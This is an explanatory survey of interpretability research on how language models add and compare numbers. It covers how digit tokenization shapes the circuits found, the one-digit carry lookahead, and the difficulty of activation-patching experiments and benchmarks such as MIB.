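When a swap worked, it was selective. Swapping the hundreds neurons in Llama 3 8B raised the average probability of the intended sum from 0.2 to 45.8 percent, while no other mixture of the two answers' digits gained more than about 5 percentage points. But the original answer lost 77 points, and all the mixtures together gained only 52. The other 25 points went to numbers that were not mixtures of the two answers, so the swap often damaged the calculation instead of changing one digit. The 70B model usually still gave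 the original answer after a swap, which suggests that other components carry the same information.

The lack of carries is a more serious restriction, because without them the columns are independent. A separate test on Llama 3 8B used 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens column gives 12 and produces a carry. The researchers copied the activations of the tens neurons from this sum into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 528 if the neurons conveyed only the digit, or 628 if they also conveyed the carry. The probability of answers like 528 rose much more than that of answers like 628. A similar test on the units circuit gave the same result. Llama therefore seems to handle carries outside these circuits, but the study did not find where.

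### One circuit or two in Gemma?

Gemma 2 9B was the only model in the study with single-digit tokens. Information about both numbers reaches the equals sign around layer 28. From there to the last layer, 70 to 90 percent of the neurons in each layer distinguish the digit pairs in the hundreds column. Many neurons also distinguish the tens pairs in layers 28 to 31, but few do after that. No neuron passed the threshold for distinguishing the units pairs.

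The researchers concluded that Gemma has one dominant circuit for producing the next digit, plus a smaller one that may check whether a carry affects that digit. Replacing the dominant circuit's activations with those from another problem raised the probability of that problem's first digit by about 90 percentage points. The researchers call this result "somewhat trivial" because the swap replaces most of what the MLP layers contribute.

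Their guess about the smaller circuit was right. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann swapped Gemma's tens neurons in layers 28 to 31, using pairs of sums like those that had tested carries in Llama, such as 347 + 482 and 347 + 231. Over 200 pairs, the probability of the original first digit (here 5) fell by 49.6 points, and the probability of the first digit with a carry (here 6) rose by 48.8 points.

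The tens neurons give the clearest sign that the two models compute differently. In Llama, they set the tens digit of the answer and mostly leave out the carry. In Gemma, they indicate whether to add a carry to the hundreds digit. This test could not have shown an effect on Gemma's tens digit, because Gemma writes that digit in a later pass.

The group has summarised these results in two conflicting ways. According to the abstract of *Modular Arithmetic*, digit-position circuits exist "independently of model size and of tokenization strategy". In 2026, Baeumel and colleagues cited the same study as finding three circuits in models with multi-digit tokens but only one in models with single-digit tokens. The later summary is closer to the data, since Gemma has no units circuit at the equals sign and its tens circuit soon fades. But it leaves out the carry circuit, whose role the group had confirmed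 and which gives Gemma two circuits with different jobs at the equals sign.

The count of two covers only one digit position. After writing the 5 in 578, Gemma still has to write the 7 and the 8, and the study did not examine whether it reuses the same neurons for them. The result therefore shows that Gemma works out roughly one digit per pass, but it doesn't show that a single circuit handles the whole sum.

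The circuit evidence for single-digit tokens comes from this one model, but probes provide evidence from another family. Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes at the equals sign of two-number sums. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the probes predicted the hundreds digit of the answer well and the tens digit less well, and their accuracy on the units digit never exceeded 24 percent. In Llama 3 8B, they predicted all three digits well.

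### A lookahead of one digit

A carry circuit that covers only the next column sometimes has too little information to determine the carry. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the answer starts with 3 or 4 depending on the units. *The Lookahead Limitation* proposes that language models look only one digit ahead and choose at random when that digit does not settle the carry.

Suppose a model is adding *k* numbers and the digits in the next column add up to *t*. The carry into that column can be anything from 0 to *m* = ⌊9*k*/10⌋. The carry out of it must therefore lie between

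⌊*t*/10⌋ and ⌊(*t* + *m*)/10⌋.

If these are equal, looking one digit ahead is enough. With two numbers, *m* is 1 and only *t* = 9 causes trouble. With four numbers, *m* is 3, so any total ending in 7, 8 or 9 does. One of the paper's examples is 186 + 261 + 198 + 256:

1. The hundreds add up to 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6.
2. The tens add up to 8 + 6 + 9 + 5 = 28. With a carry of 0 to 3 from the units, the total could be 28 to 31, so the carry into the hundreds is either 2 or 3.
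3. The answer therefore starts with 8 or 9, and the tens column can't show which.
4. The units add up to 21, which makes the tens total 30 and the carry 3. The answer is 901.

A model that writes the highest digit first has to commit itself before step 4.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in the first version of *The Lookahead Limitation*, measured how accuracy falls as sums get longer. They gave three models 5,000 problems of each length, with three-digit numbers and no solved examples in the prompt. These are the percentages of answers that were entirely correct:

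| Numbers to add | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.4 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| 3 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 95.5 |
| 4 | 41.7 | 37.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 20.4 | 15.1 | 25.9 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 11.0 |

Carries can explain only part of this decline. In sums of four numbers, Mistral got the units digit right 64 percent of the time and Gemma 58 percent, even though no carry enters the units column. Some of these errors may result from a wrong first digit, because the models sometimes change later digits to values that keep the answer near the right total. For example, a model that starts its answer to 246 + 155 with 3 tends to write 391, which is close to the correct 401.

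Sums of two numbers give a more precise test. The later version of the paper sorts them by what happens in the tens column, with 100 problems of each type. The table gives the accuracy on the hundreds digit, in percent:

| Example | Tens column | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | No carry | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| 236 + 125 = 361 | Receives a carry but passes none on | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
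| 252 + 163 = 415 | Produces a carry itself | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | Adds up to 9 and passes a carry on | 77 | 68 | 94 | 100 |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | Adds up to 9 with no carry | 71 | 75 | 80 | 100 |

The models with single-digit tokens fail almost only when the tens add up to 9, as the hypothesis predicts, but their accuracy on those problems is too high for it to be strictly true. A model with no information about the units can't tell the last two types apart. It would get one type right when it assumed a carry and the other when it didn't, so its accuracies on the two should add up to about 100 percent. The sums are 148 percent for Mistral, 143 for Gemma 2 2B and 174 for Gemma 2 9B, so these models must have some information about the units, even if it is unreliable. The noisy estimate of the carry that Wen and colleagues proposed for Qwen3-4B would produce this pattern.

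The paper's predicted accuracies also need correcting. It predicts 97.4 percent for the first digit of a two-number sum by treating all 19 possible column totals as equally likely. With evenly distributed digits, a total of 9 comes up 10 percent of the time, so guessing at random in those cases would give 95 percent accuracy. Gemma 2 9B reached 98.8 percent.

For four numbers, the paper predicts 88 percent accuracy. A model that chose the likelier carry instead of a random one would get the hundreds digit right about 95 percent of the time. If the tens total ends in 7, for example, only a carry of 3 from the units changes the hundreds digit, and that happens about 2 percent of the time. As the sums get longer, Mistral and the Gemma 2 models stay close to the paper's predictions or fall below them, but this is weak evidence for the hypothesis because a one-digit lookahead would allow much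 higher accuracy.

### Why both tokenizers lead to the same limit

Llama 3 8B made no mistakes in the table's two difficult rows, where every carry stays inside one token. To see what happens when a carry crosses between tokens, Baeumel and colleagues had the model add six-digit numbers, which its tokenizer splits into two three-digit tokens.

One example is 111382 + 111634 = 223016. Llama writes 223 first, and the last digit of 223 depends on a carry from the second three-digit chunk. The hundreds digits in that chunk, 3 and 6, add up to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the tens. Llama's accuracy on that last digit dropped sharply on sums like this. It was higher when the hundreds produced the carry by themselves. Llama 3 70B got the digit right 79 percent of the time when there was no carry, 67 percent when the hundreds produced the carry, and 48 percent when the carry started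 in the tens and passed through the hundreds.

This error would be surprising if Llama added whole chunks, as in base 1,000. The second column would then be 382 + 634 = 1016, which carries regardless of the digits that follow. Llama seems to use only the first digit of the next token to predict a carry. It therefore loses some of the advantage of large chunks, since the leading digits of two chunks leave a carry uncertain far more often than the whole chunks do.

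Models with different circuits can share this limit. The circuits determine how much of the answer a model produces in one pass, and the lookahead determines how far beyond that it can account for a carry. Gemma produces one digit and checks the next. Llama produces three digits and apparently checks the one after them. In a sum with a six-digit answer, Gemma can therefore run into an unresolved carry at any of the first four digits, but Llama can do so only at the boundary between its two tokens.

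Gemma and Llama may both look only one digit ahead because that digit determines the carry in 90 percent of two-number sums. Using more digits would reduce training loss only a little. But the carry circuit has been found only in Gemma. The evidence for Llama comes from its errors, which could have a different internal cause.

### Small transformers that look further ahead

Single-digit tokens do not force a model to stop at one digit. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer from random weights on nothing but addition, with one token per digit. They worked out most of its procedure. For a digit in the middle of the answer, three attention heads examine three neighbouring columns:

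- One head finds the last digit of the sum in the current column, which has ten possible values.
- Another determines whether the next column to the right carries, adds up to exactly 9, or does neither.
- The third determines whether the column after that carries.

The MLP then combines these results. There are only 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, so it can store the correct digit for each. In 147 + 255, for example, the hundreds digits add up to 3, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units carry. The tens therefore carry too, and the hundreds digit of the answer is 4. The model gets this right by looking two digits ahead, which a one-digit lookahead can't do.

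The model fails when a carry has to pass through two columns. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the carry from the units passes through both the tens and the hundreds, and the model has no head for the extra step. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from the model's procedure and then confirmed it, which is good evidence that they understood the main steps. They did not work out how the model computes the first two digits of the answer, and they inferred the MLP's role from its size without testing it.

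Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, removed the limit by using two or three layers and training on many more sums with long carries. Of their 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems. In the procedure they describe, each column starts in one of three states:

- 1 if its digits add up to 10 or more, so it certainly carries;
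- 0 if they add up to 8 or less, so it certainly doesn't;
- U if they add up to 9, so the carry is uncertain.

The model then replaces each U with the state of the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the states from left to right are U, U and 1. The tens state becomes 1, and then the hundreds state does too, so the answer, 1003, must start with 1.

Quirke and colleagues tested this on four models. When they patched just the activation that decided a carry, only the answer digit affected by that carry changed. They also kept 48 of the 152 components of a five-digit model and replaced the others with their average activations. The model retained 94 percent of its accuracy, but it retained none when the 48 components were chosen at random.

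Both the extra layer and the training data seem to matter. In one-layer models, including more sums with long carries in the training data sped up training but did not improve the final result. Mistral and Gemma have dozens of layers, so a lack of depth is unlikely to limit them. Long carries are rare in ordinary numbers, and a model trained on text has much else to learn. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models use their procedure.

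### Comparing numbers across model families

In a comparison such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", the tokenizer affects only how a model reads the numbers, because every model answers with a single word, whereas in addition it also affects what the model has to write. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied such comparisons in four Qwen models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all of which answered at least 98 percent correctly. Qwen and Gemma read single digits, while Llama reads 1923 as 192 and 3.

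Bhardia and colleagues patched activations between each question and a version with the numbers swapped. In Qwen2.5 3B, two attention heads in layer 24 had by far the largest effects. The activations leaving that layer clearly separated questions answered yes from those answered no, but the activations entering it did not. Adding a vector along the main direction of either head's output often reversed the answer. The other Qwen models had one or two heads with a similar role.

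In Llama, the two kinds of question separated at layer 13, before the most influential head in layer 15. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, before the most influential head in layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models spread the comparison over many components. Gemma thus resembles Llama more than it resembles Qwen, although Gemma and Qwen both use single-digit tokens. If the tokenizer determined the circuit, Gemma should have resembled Qwen instead.

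The families differ less sharply than this suggests. On the patching measure, where 1 is the full effect, Llama's top two heads scored 0.23 and 0.09, while Qwen2.5 7B's scored 0.22 and 0.13. By this measure, Llama's computation is at least as concentrated. The test for separation also used only the two main directions of variation, so it could have missed an answer that was already present in other directions.

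Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B also differ in developer, training data, size and depth, so the tokenizer may not explain differences in how they compute. The addition results are somewhat more reliable, because Llama 3 and OLMo 2 also come from different developers and both have circuits for all three digits. These results also agree with the probes in the much smaller models trained by Baeumel and colleagues, which differed only in their tokens. A comparable test for language models would train two on the same text with different rules for tokenizing digits, then look for Gemma's carry circuit in both.

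## Why do intervention experiments need tokens that line up?

Much of what researchers know about how models add comes from models that process a number as one token, partly because these models are easier to study with activation patching. This method copies activations from one prompt into another, so researchers must match tokens between the prompts and have an output token that shows whether the answer changed. Both are harder when each digit is a separate token.

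### What a patching experiment assumes

In a standard experiment, the researcher runs the model on a second prompt, the counterfactual, saves an activation, and copies it into the same position in a run on the original prompt. The researcher then compares the scores the model gives to the two prompts' answers when predicting the next token. The copying only makes sense if the two prompts have the same number of tokens and the tokens at each position play the same role. The comparison only works if the first token of the answer shows which answer the model is giving. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, for example, pairs "10 + 50 =" with "27 + 13 =" and keeps the prompts in each pair equally long so that copying by position is "well-defined".

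Besides being the same length, prompts need the same kind of word at each position. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The answer is Mary, the indirect object, because John is the one giving the drink. They generated their prompts from 15 templates, so the same position could hold a name in one prompt and a verb in another. They therefore replaced activations with averages taken only over prompts from the same template, which removed information about which names appeared but kept information about grammar.

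### Logit difference and faithfulness

Wang and colleagues scored each prompt by its logit difference, here the logit of Mary minus the logit of John. The average was 3.56. A model's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its logits, so a difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John. GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49 percent, since the sentence could also continue with a word such as "the". The logit difference measures only the choice between the two names.

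Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, use the logit difference to score whole circuits. They replace every activation outside the circuit with its value from the counterfactual and measure the logit difference *m* between the original answer and the counterfactual one. The circuit's faithfulness is

(*m* circuit − *m* empty) / (*m* full − *m* empty),

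where "full" is the unaltered model and "empty" is the model with every component replaced. Suppose the full model favours the right answer by 4, and the empty circuit favours the counterfactual answer by 4, so that its *m* is −4. A circuit with an *m* of 3.2 then has a faithfulness of 7.2 / 8 = 0.9. The ratio can exceed 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

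Larger circuits usually score better on faithfulness, so Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them. One of their two summary scores is the area between the faithfulness curve and the horizontal line at 1. The best score is 0, which means the circuits match the full model at every size.

### When a number loses a digit

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model uses the first number in 347 + 231 = and chooses 98 + 231 = as the counterfactual. With multi-digit tokenization, both prompts have four tokens and 98 sits exactly where 347 did. With single-digit tokenization, every later token moves one place to the left:

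| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 | 7 | + | 2 | 3 | 1 | = |
| Counterfactual | 9 | 8 | + | 2 | 3 | 1 | = | |

A patch at position 7 would now overwrite the activations at the last digit of 231 with those from the equals sign, where the model computes its answer. A patch at position 8 would be impossible because the source prompt has no token there.

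The researcher could instead match tokens by role, copying from equals sign to equals sign and from each digit of 231 to the same digit. This fixes most of the table, but 98 has no hundreds digit, so the 3 in 347 still has no counterpart. The copied activations also come from one position earlier, so they may contain position information that is wrong for their new location. Writing 098 would make the prompts the same length, but people rarely write numbers that way, so the model might treat 098 differently from 98.

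It is easier to use only numbers of the same length, such as 347 and 298. Baeumel and her co-authors used only three-digit numbers when they patched neurons in Gemma 2 9B, which reads each digit as a separate token. But such an experiment can't show how the model determines whether a first digit stands for hundreds or tens, which it has to do whenever the length varies. The same problem arises with larger numbers in models that have multi-digit tokens, since 999 is one token in Llama 3 and 1000 is two.

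### When two answers start with the same digit

Some prompts do line up, such as 347 + 231 = and 347 + 241 = under either scheme. A multi-digit model has a separate logit for each answer, 578 and 588, so the logit difference changes when a patch moves the model from one answer to the other. A single-digit model outputs 5 first for both prompts. The logit difference at the first token is therefore the logit of 5 minus itself, which is 0 whatever the researcher patches. The faithfulness of any circuit is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

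Different addition problems often have answers that start with the same digit. Of all sums of two two-digit numbers, 60 percent are at least 100 and therefore start with 1. Any two of these sums picked at random have a 39 percent chance of starting with the same digit.

Discarding those pairs makes the score computable again, but the score then measures only the first digit. Suppose the two answers are 578 and 778. A patch that changed the model's answer from 578 to 712 would score as well as one that changed it to 778. Since Gemma 2 9B seems to compute little more than the first digit at the equals sign, the search would find the components that produce that digit and could miss those that produce the other digits.

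### Names and years that fit the method

Researchers usually choose material that avoids the problem. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are single tokens for GPT-2. They could therefore replace the names in a prompt with three random others without shifting the other tokens, and the right answer was always a single token. For *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues confirmed that each of 166 first names, placed after "I am", took one token in all four language models they tested. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of GPT-2 small, uses the same task partly because a single-token answer makes success "easy to score".

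*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies how GPT-2 completes the second year in unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732 into 17 and 32, so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. But 1700 is a single token, so 17 is never followed by 00 in the tokenized form of ordinary text, and GPT-2 isn't trained to predict 00 there. Hanna and colleagues therefore removed all single-token years, mainly multiples of 100 and years in the twentieth century, which left 768 years between 1000 and 1899.

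For the counterfactual, they changed the last two digits of the first year to 01. This kept every token in its place, since 1701 splits into 17 and 01. Because many answers are correct, they replaced the logit difference with the total probability of all later years minus the total probability of all others:

Σ *p*(*y*) for *y* > 32 − Σ *p*(*y*) for *y* ≤ 32.

GPT-2 averaged 81.7 percent on this measure. The circuit they found consists of the last four MLP layers and a few attention heads. The heads copy the last two digits of the first year to the end of the sentence, and MLP layers then raise the probability of later years. When only the circuit received the real year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was 72.7 percent. When they swapped these inputs, the score fell to −36.6 percent.

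The experiment depends on GPT-2's tokenizer putting the last two digits of a year in one token. Llama 3 splits 1732 into 173 and 2, and 1745 into 174 and 5, so its input wouldn't normally contain 17 followed by a two-digit token. A model with single-digit tokens would output 3 or 4 after 17, and a 3 could begin 1739, which is right, or 1731, which is wrong.

### What the MIB benchmark left out

The arithmetic task in *MIB* shows most clearly how a tokenizer can determine which models researchers study. It contains about 75,000 additions and subtractions of numbers with one or two digits, in six wordings. Mueller and colleagues tested four language models on it:

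| Model | Additions correct (percent) | Subtractions correct (percent) | Arithmetic circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 88 | Tested |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65 | 43 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37 | 29 | Not tested |
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 10 | Not tested |

Mueller and colleagues explain in a footnote that they left out Gemma and Qwen because these models give each digit its own token. This was a problem for their circuit score, which uses a logit difference and so compares two tokens. They still measured both models' accuracy by letting them write as many tokens as the correct answer has and comparing the whole number.

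As a result, the benchmark's arithmetic circuits all come from Llama. The best methods found small circuits that reproduce Llama's arithmetic preferences almost perfectly, scoring 0.00 compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen circuits. These results don't show whether the same methods would work on arithmetic in Gemma or Qwen.

Besides the tokenizer, low accuracy was a possible reason to exclude them. The benchmark became the basis of an open competition later in 2025, and in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) say that both projects focus on combinations of model and task with at least 75 percent accuracy. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B fall short of that on arithmetic. The competition's arithmetic circuits again come only from Llama.

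Low accuracy may partly reflect how a model writes numbers. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, the larger Qwen2.5 7B got 28.6 percent of addition problems right when they were written like "10 + 50 =", 85.0 percent when the prompt asked for the sum, and 17.2 percent when it asked how much one number plus the other is. The model's ability to add two-digit numbers seems unlikely to vary this much. Qwen2.5 has a separate token for the space before a number, so a test that checks only the next token for the answer could count a correct answer as wrong.

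### The search for a carry

In the other track of *MIB*, which includes Gemma, the researcher starts with a hypothesis about how a model solves a task and tests whether some part of its activations represents one variable in that hypothesis. For addition, the variable is the carry from the ones column. In 17 + 25 = 42, the ones add to 12, so the carry is 1. In 30 + 47 = 77, the carry is 0. If the researcher copies just the carry from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32.

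Mueller and colleagues searched for the carry at the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt, at each layer. They tried swapping the whole activation, selected parts of it, and directions that they had trained to produce the predicted answers. The scores are the percentages of swaps that led to exactly the predicted answer:

| What they swapped | Gemma 2 2B, average of layers | Gemma 2 2B, best layer | Llama 3.1 8B, average of layers | Llama 3.1 8B, best layer |
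|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 29 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| Selected entries | 33 | 43 | 47 | 58 |
| Selected principal components | 32 | 44 | 37 | 56 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 32 | 44 | 38 | 55 |
| Trained directions | 31 | 35 | 54 | 65 |

Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks an activation down into many features, few of which are active at once.

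Mueller and colleagues describe Gemma's results as chance and Llama's as "only faint signs of success". They think the difference is probably due to tokenization, since only Llama reads a two-digit number as one token. In the competition, nobody submitted a new method for the carry in Gemma, but one team submitted one for Llama. It scored 53 on average and 65 at the best layer, about the same as the trained directions.

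Even Llama's scores are weaker evidence than they look. Half of the test consists of pairs such as 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82, which have the same tens digits but differ in the carry. Removing the carry from the first sum should give 82, which is also the answer to the second, so a swap that copies the answer's tens digit passes even if it contains no separate carry. The other half uses unrelated sums, for which this shortcut rarely works. Mueller and colleagues found what looked like a carry in Llama's middle layers with the first kind of pair, but reported "total failure" with the second. Copying the tens digit could therefore account for a score of around 50.

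Gemma also writes the tens digit first when the answer has two digits, so the shortcut should work there too. It should fail when the answer has three digits. In 57 + 66 = 123, removing the carry gives 113. Llama writes either answer as one token, but Gemma's first token is 1 in both cases, and the difference appears only in the next digit, one forward pass later. The tokenizer could lower Gemma's score in this way, but we can't confirm this from the published scores because they combine answers of both lengths.

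The two models also differ in size, training and ability. Mueller and colleagues kept only problems that the model answered correctly, which removes Gemma's errors but may leave Gemma with a different and easier set of sums. Baeumel and colleagues found a carry in Gemma 2 9B, so single-digit tokens don't by themselves prevent researchers from finding one. But that model is much larger than Gemma 2 2B, and their experiment swapped neurons in four layers at once.

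### Undefined, expensive or too narrow

These cases have different obstacles and need different solutions. Some experiments are undefined. No activation in "98 + 231 =" corresponds to the hundreds digit of 347, and the logit difference between 578 and 588 at the first digit is always 0 because both numbers start with 5. The researcher has to choose other prompts or another measure, since more computing power wouldn't help.

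Other experiments are possible but take a lot of compute. Patching every position in 347 + 231 = at one layer takes four patches in a model with multi-digit tokens. A model with single-digit tokens has eight positions when it writes the first digit of the answer, nine when it writes the second and ten when it writes the third, for a total of 27 combinations of position and output digit. Searching for a circuit already takes a lot of compute, because testing each connection separately requires at least one forward pass per connection. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small and about a million in Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues left out methods that would have taken more than a week.

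An experiment may also run, but its result may be narrower. If a researcher uses only three-digit numbers and keeps only answers whose first digits differ, patching works in Gemma or Qwen, but the circuit explains only how the model chooses the first digit. If Mueller and colleagues had used only two-digit numbers and filtered the answers in a similar way, their scores would have described one digit in Gemma and Qwen but the whole answer in Llama, so a benchmark could not have compared them fairly. Some newer methods relax these requirements by scoring several tokens together.

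### What the selection does to published findings

When a method works best on certain models, most of the published findings are about those models. The main studies of single-token addition repeatedly examined Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J. Their agreement that late MLP layers produce the answer is therefore partly agreement about the same few models, and it is weaker evidence about Qwen, Mistral or Gemma than one would expect from the number of papers.

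The preference for multi-digit tokens extends beyond patching. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) analyses how attention connects the numbers in a sequence, treating each three-digit number as one point in a network. It uses only models that tokenize numbers as Llama 3 does. According to the paper, Gemma 4 gives each digit its own token, and the paper leaves combining digits into numbers to future work.

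Whether researchers can run these experiments depends on the task as well as the model. Bhardia and colleagues could patch Qwen and Gemma on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" because swapping the two numbers doesn't shift any token positions and the answer is a single word. As a result, researchers have more evidence about how these models compare numbers than about how they add them, even though addition is studied more often.

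The need for tokens that line up also affects which inputs researchers use within one model. Byte-pair encoding gives single tokens to frequent strings, so a study restricted to single-token names mostly covers common names. Hanna and colleagues had to do the reverse and exclude the years that were most common in GPT-2's training data, so their circuit might not explain how the model continues a sentence about a war that began in 1939.

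A circuit found on convenient inputs may not work on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* tested 136 pairs of versions of the same task, such as sums of two and three numbers, to see whether the circuit for one version also worked on the other. The circuits worked in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. One change that failed in both directions replaced names such as Mary with labels such as "Person X". These labels take more than one token, although the answer was still a single letter. The change also makes the sentences less natural, so the number of tokens may not be the cause.

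Readers often can't account for the tokenizer's effects because papers don't mention it. Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. Only about 10 percent reported how their models tokenize numbers. Another 69 percent compared models with different schemes without saying so. Most work of this kind measures performance rather than mechanisms, but a reader would need the same information to judge whether a circuit found in Llama might explain a result in Qwen.

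## Can intervention methods handle numbers and answers that span several tokens?

Researchers can now score an answer of several tokens as a whole and combine results from prompts of different lengths, so they can use patching on many problems that a comparison of two single tokens can't handle. A harder problem that remains is that when a patch changes the first digit of an answer, it also changes the text the model uses to generate the second.

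### Scoring every token of the answer

In a single-digit model, the first token can't distinguish 578 from 588, so the simplest repair is to score all three digits. The researcher adds a possible answer to the prompt and records the probability the model gives to each of its tokens when the earlier ones are already in place. The score of an answer *a* is the sum

*S*(*a*) = log *p*(*a*₁) + log *p*(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log *p*(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂).

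Researchers call this teacher forcing. It costs little, because the model can process an answer in one run if it doesn't have to write it. The first digit now drops out of the comparison:

*S*(578) − *S*(588) = log *p*(7 | 5) − log *p*(8 | 5) + log *p*(8 | 5, 7) − log *p*(8 | 5, 8).

The last two terms should also nearly cancel, since the answer ends in 8 either way. The score therefore depends mainly on the tens digit, the one that differs.

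Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, used this score to study how two models that accept images read the value of a bar in a chart. They changed the height of a bar by one step of the axis, which was 5 or 10 units. A change from 23 to 28 would leave the first digit alone, so a score based on that digit would miss it. They then copied activations from the run on the original chart into the run on the changed one. If *M* is the score of the original answer minus the score of the changed answer, the recovery ratio is

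*R* = (*M* patched − *M* changed) / (*M* original − *M* changed).

*R* works like the single-token measure of a patch's effect, so a value of 1 means the patch fully restores the original preference. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, patching the part of the image around the top of the bar gave an average *R* of 0.78, while patching the part of the bar that stayed the same gave 0.33. The gap was similar in InternVL3.5 8B, where the averages were 0.94 and 0.49.

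The ratio compares only two answers, so a patch that made the model write 912 could still have a high *R* if it also made 578 more likely than 588. Differences in answer length also affect the comparison. Unless the score includes the token that ends the answer, 57 can never score lower than 578, because each further token adds a logarithm that is at most zero. Even when scoring the whole answer, Niu and colleagues still had to replace words in the question with ones that had the same number of tokens in the same positions.

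### Next-token and joint-token patching

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, describes almost all mechanistic work as limited to tasks with a single output token, and proposes two measures for longer outputs. Both compare the model's full probability distributions before and after a patch, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a second answer. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

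*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)),

which is 0 when the two distributions are the same. Let *p* be the original model's distribution, *q* the patched model's, and *c* the correct first token. For an answer of two tokens, the measures are

- next-token patching: *D*(*p*(*t*₁) ‖ *q*(*t*₁)) + *D*(*p*(*t*₂ | *c*) ‖ *q*(*t*₂ | *c*));
- joint-token patching: *D*(*p*(*t*₁) ‖ *q*(*t*₁)) + Σ *p*(*t*₁) *D*(*p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) ‖ *q*(*t*₂ | *t*₁)), with the sum over every possible first token.

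Next-token patching examines the second token only after a correct first token. Joint-token patching also examines it after each wrong first token the model might write, weighted by that token's probability.

The difference between next-token and joint-token patching matters when the model is unsure of the first digit. For example, a model asked for 246 + 155, which is 401, might start its answer with 4 on 70 percent of runs and with 3 on the rest. After a 3, models tend to continue with 91. Next-token patching leaves out whatever produces that 9, while joint-token patching gives it a weight of 30 percent. If the model is almost certain of the 4, the two measures will usually be close.

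Next-token patching takes much less computation than joint-token patching. For a three-digit answer, it needs three distributions from each version of the model. Joint-token patching needs 1 + 10 + 100 = 111, even if the ten digits are the only possible tokens. Real vocabularies have many thousands of tokens, so in practice researchers would have to estimate the sum from a sample of answers.

Sun used next-token patching on addition in Gemma 2 2B, one of the models that *MIB* left out of its arithmetic circuits because they tokenize each digit separately. Each of the two numbers had one to eight digits, giving 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun ranked the model's connections by estimated importance, then compared the rankings. At a correlation cutoff of 0.6, the combinations formed about five groups. For example, sums with a longer first number were grouped separately from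 sums with a longer second number. Gemma's accuracy also depended on whether the longer number came first or second, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. At a cutoff of 0.4, all 64 combinations formed a single group, so the circuits for different lengths still have much in common.

This experiment shows that single-digit tokens don't prevent researchers from searching for arithmetic circuits. It provides less evidence about how Gemma adds, because the measure combines all the digits of the answer and a connection can rank highly because of any one of them. The divergence also measures the size of a change but not its direction, so it can't show whether a patch turned 578 into 588, as a specific hypothesis might predict. Each patch still used two sums with the same lengths.

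### Matching parts of a prompt instead of positions

Automatic searches for circuits usually add up a connection's effects over all positions in the prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this distorts the results in two ways. If a connection has an effect of +100 at one position and −100 at another, its total is zero and the search misses it. A connection with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. They measured both problems on the task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with Mary or John. For each problem, switching to a total that avoids it changed about 17 percent of the connections in the top 1 percent, compared with about 4 percent between different samples of the same data.

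Their method scores each connection separately at each position and includes the attention connections between positions. To combine prompts of different lengths, it uses a schema, which divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans. "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject, although the second has more tokens. The method works as follows:

1. It estimates the effect of every connection between individual tokens in each prompt.
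2. It adds up the effects of all connections that run between the same two spans, then averages these totals over the prompts.
3. It builds a circuit from the spans with the strongest connections.
4. To test the circuit on a particular prompt, it turns each connection between spans back into connections between tokens.

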